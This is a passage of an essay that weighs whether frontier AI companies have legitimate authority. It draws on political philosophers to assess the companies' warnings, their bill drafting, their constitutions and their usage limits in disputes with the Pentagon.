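The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives knowledge more weight. He thinks an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Based on the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), his argument has five steps:

1. People have reasons to act that don't depend on anybody's orders. A start-up has reason to protect its AI models from thieves, for example.
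2. An authority should base its orders on those reasons.
3. People sometimes act on their reasons better by following the authority than by working out each case themselves.
4. When they do, the order replaces their own judgement on the matter instead of being one more thing to weigh.
5. The authority therefore binds those people on those matters.

A start-up with only one security engineer might protect its models better by following Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's security rules than by writing its own. On Raz's account, the larger company could then have some authority over the start-up's security. That authority wouldn't extend to a rival with equally good engineers, or to whether the United States should slow AI down. Raz thought authority varied in this way from person to person and subject to subject, and he doubted that even states have as much of it as they claim.

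He also made an exception for decisions that people should make for themselves. Government psychologists might choose people's friends better than they would themselves, but people should still choose their own. A country's decision about how far to automate its work seems similar. The exception is less convincing for decisions about a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because getting the answer right matters more there.

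Critics think Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to demand obedience. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow someone who has no right to demand obedience. If he is right, a company might sometimes be worth obeying even though it has no right to rule.

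Political authority also requires people to know whom to follow. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens often have no good reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains general authority over a country. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the condition holds, AI companies would have serious difficulty meeting it, because much of the evidence about their reliability is inside the companies. Raz and Estlund start from very different ideas, but neither gives the builders of AI a general right to decide.

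### Standards for institutions that nobody elected

Many unelected institutions make rules, so political scientists have looked for other ways to judge them. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) used Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government by the people, for the people" to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, requires that people's preferences shape decisions. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires that government solve their common problems and that courts, individual rights and other checks stop rulers from abusing their power.

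The companies' case rests mostly on output. If a company's safety rules prevented a catastrophe, it would have solved a common problem, but the public would have had no part in making the rules. The company would also lack some of the checks that Scharpf includes under output, since voters can't remove its chief executive.

Elected governments have a related problem because their decisions can affect people who have no vote. Scharpf pointed out that interest rates set by Germany's central bank could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the bank's policy. An American law on frontier AI could similarly protect or endanger people who can't vote in American elections. International agreements don't give most countries much of a say either. According to Chesterman, the United Nations estimated in 2024 that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI governance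 initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without a world electorate. The paper is not about companies, but its standards are useful for judging any rule-maker without a democratic mandate.

| Standard | What it asks | How frontier AI companies do |
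|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Do democratic states keep agreeing to the arrangement? | California lets developers set their own risk thresholds, but this covers only rules for themselves |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does the institution avoid persistent serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights? | Disputed, particularly over military and surveillance uses |
| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that no practical alternative would provide much better? | Strong on technical knowledge, weaker if a public agency had the same access and enough money |
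| Integrity | Does it behave as it says it will? | Mixed: Anthropic admitted evaluators but dropped its 2023 promise on training; OpenAI paused training but gave evaluators less access than Altman promised |
| Openness | Can outsiders get the information they need and challenge the terms on which they hold the institution to account? | Improving, though companies still control most of the evidence |

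Buchanan and Keohane think an institution can partly meet the three middle standards, but they are stricter about openness. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, they think people should presume it is illegitimate. They compare outsiders to someone buying a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. METR does this kind of inspection at Anthropic, but it can't show the public everything it found.

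### Why a company's constitution is not enough

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, rejects the idea that competence alone gives anyone a right to power. He asks what power is for, how people use it and who has it, and a good purpose answers only the first question. He applies these questions to companies as well as states, and expects better answers as the stakes rise.

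Lazar argues that powerful people owe the whole political community an explanation, even if a particular decision harms nobody. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables by computer and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident can't tell whether the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because people must be able to find out who holds power over them and why.

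He includes decisions about which requests ChatGPT refuses. OpenAI would have to explain its system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the right people were using their power properly. It wouldn't have to explain every refusal, and an explanation alone wouldn't be enough to make the people using that power the right ones.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), Gilad Abiri applies this point to private rule-making. He argues that when companies decide what AI systems will say or show, they make rules that work much like public ones. He wants public authorship, meaning that institutions people already recognise as speaking for them would write and revise these rules. A legislature could do this, or a regulator could supervise an industry code. People would also need reasons they could understand and a way to appeal to an impartial reviewer.

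Companies have tried to earn acceptance by copying public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, has a charter, reviews decisions about what users may post, and publishes reasoned opinions like a court's. Abiri accepts that this can make Meta's decisions less arbitrary. But the board can justify only how Meta uses its power over speech, not why Meta should have that power.

He made a similar criticism of Anthropic in April, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026). In January, the company had published a 79-page "constitution", comparable to OpenAI's Model Spec, that describes the values it wants Claude to have. The document ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that use Claude, then those of individual users. Abiri thought the constitution was serious and admirably open, but argued that publishing it didn't make Anthropic accountable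 to the people it affects.

Anthropic had also tried involving the public in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. The results show that public input can change the rules, but 1,000 Americans invited by a company couldn't authorise rules for users in dozens of countries.

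Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and that belief can be wrong. He cites a survey in China in which orderly legal procedures made respondents more accepting of government policies, even online censorship. A company could likewise win public acceptance without deserving it. Public authorship is a better test if the public can really change the rules, and Abiri warns against consultations that are only ceremonial.

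### Publishing a warning

These tests are least demanding for a company that only publishes a warning. Like a doctor's diagnosis, a warning gives people a reason to believe something but doesn't oblige them to do anything, so Estlund's question about who made the company boss barely arises. The company should be honest, disclose its interests and provide what evidence it safely can. It doesn't need a mandate from voters, and requiring one would silence some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

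Even so, a warning can give a company some power. Lazar counts influence over people's beliefs as power when those people can't influence the company in return. If OpenAI announced that a secret model could shut down a power grid, the public could only trust the company or ignore it. Letting an outside body test the claim would reduce that imbalance.

Writers who warn about AI can also end up speaking for everyone. Chesterman found the word "we" more than 400 times in a book on AI governance, and objected that it hid the different kinds of power held by states, international institutions and technology companies. The "we" in Amodei's title *We Must Pace the Frontier* is similarly unclear, because it could include the public even though the companies choose the pace.

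### Drafting a law for legislators

When a company drafts a bill, it tries to shape a law that others would have to obey. Legislators can still reject the bill, so the company doesn't need a legislature's authority to draft it. In Estlund's terms, the company resembles an expert witness, who may explain the evidence to a jury but may not vote on the verdict. If Congress debated the bill properly and passed it, people would normally have a duty to obey it, even if a company had written most of it.

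That duty depends on a genuine debate. Legislators need to know who wrote the draft and what the author stands to gain, and they need time to hear from opponents. The public couldn't debate Anthropic's confidential draft bill until it leaked, although Congress would presumably have had to publish any bill before voting on it. Private lobbying is common, but it is a bigger problem when few people outside the industry can spot a weak definition.

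On Raz's account, a legislator has more reason to follow an independent expert than an equally knowledgeable lobbyist. A legislator without technical staff could do better by adopting the company's definitions than by inventing some, which might support the company's claim to authority. But Raz also requires an authority to act on the reasons of the people it directs. The legislator's reasons include protecting the public from the company, and the company's lawyers have other priorities.

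A private body that writes the standards itself needs even more justification beyond its expertise. Ball's framework provides for this by requiring such bodies to hold a licence that a public commission can revoke.

### Setting limits that a government must accept

The demand is highest when a company tells a government how it may use AI and the government has no practical way to refuse. Anthropic didn't have that much power in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two limits and quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, so the limits were conditions of a sale rather than a rule the government had to follow.

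A supplier could gain much more control once an army depended on its software. Abiri reports that the military kept using Claude during American strikes on Iran even after Trump's ban, because Claude was built too deeply into classified systems to be removed quickly. If a supplier could change the terms at that point, the government's agreement would mean little. The philosopher David Hume described a similar problem with consent. He imagined a man who was carried aboard a ship against his will and could escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard wouldn't show that the man accepted the captain's authority. Unlike him, the Pentagon entered its arrangement voluntarily, but it could still become unable to leave.

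A limit that a government can't escape needs public authorisation, known rules and a way to challenge it. Congress could provide these by banning a use of AI or by passing a law that lets suppliers restrict certain uses. Technical knowledge can't replace a decision by Congress. Amodei may well be right that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons without a human, but that is evidence for Congress to consider. Abiri praised Anthropic's resistance, but thought the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

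### The companies' best reply

A company could reply that it is only refusing to build or sell something, as a person may refuse to work for an arms manufacturer, and that it has never claimed a right to govern. If a government dislikes the terms, it can hire someone else or build its own model. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance isn't giving anyone orders, so it shouldn't need a democratic mandate to refuse.

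The government may also lack legitimacy for what it wants to do. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state which systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to anyone else. Even a democratic government can break the law. A federal judge found that the Pentagon did so when it retaliated against Anthropic. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument about competence as a reply to Estlund. Brennan needs to show only that ignorant or irrational people have no right to exercise power over others, not that experts have a right to rule. By the same reasoning, officials who don't understand a dangerous model may have no right to insist on using it.

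This is a strong defence of refusing. A company doesn't become a ruler by refusing to take part in something it believes is wrong, even if that inconveniences an elected government. In serious cases, such as a government's plan to suppress peaceful protesters, the company may have a duty to refuse.

But the reply doesn't give the company a right to govern in the government's place. If officials are incompetent, courts can stop them, legislators can restrict them and voters can replace them. If all of these fail, a company may still refuse to cooperate, but its competence doesn't entitle it to make rules for everyone else. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss applies to the company as much as to the officials.

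The defence also weakens as a company's refusal becomes harder for a government to avoid. A government that rejects one supplier's terms still has other choices. But frontier companies would in effect be making policy if they all agreed on the same terms, or if one of them could disable a system that hospitals or armies already depended on. Even if the policy were good, the public would have a much stronger claim to approve it.

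A company's right to refuse to build a model doesn't give it the right to build one. If Amodei and Altman are right about the dangers, their companies are imposing risks on billions of people who never agreed to them. A doctor who knows more than anyone else about a risky operation still needs the patient's consent. AI companies can't get consent from every person, so public authorisation is the nearest substitute. They may therefore need a stronger justification for continuing to build frontier AI than for anything they publish or any sale they refuse.

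### What would change the verdict

A company would have a stronger claim to be followed on technical questions if outsiders could check its evidence, including evidence it would rather hide. If independent evaluators repeatedly confirmed its warnings and could publish their reasons, governments might sensibly adopt some of its technical standards with little change. If the company blocked those checks, governments should trust all its warnings less, because they couldn't tell which were accurate.

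Officials would have less need for the companies' judgement if a government agency had good staff and full access to frontier models. The current US testing centre is too small to fill that role, so for now officials have more reason both to rely on the companies' knowledge and to look for people who can challenge it.

When a company limits how the government can use its AI, the most important fact is whether the government can switch suppliers in practice. If its contract lets it move to another model within weeks, it is free to reject the company's terms. If switching would take years, the same terms would need approval from Congress. That approval would count for more if legislators understood the terms and could later withdraw their approval, and for less if they agreed only because the army could no longer operate without the company.
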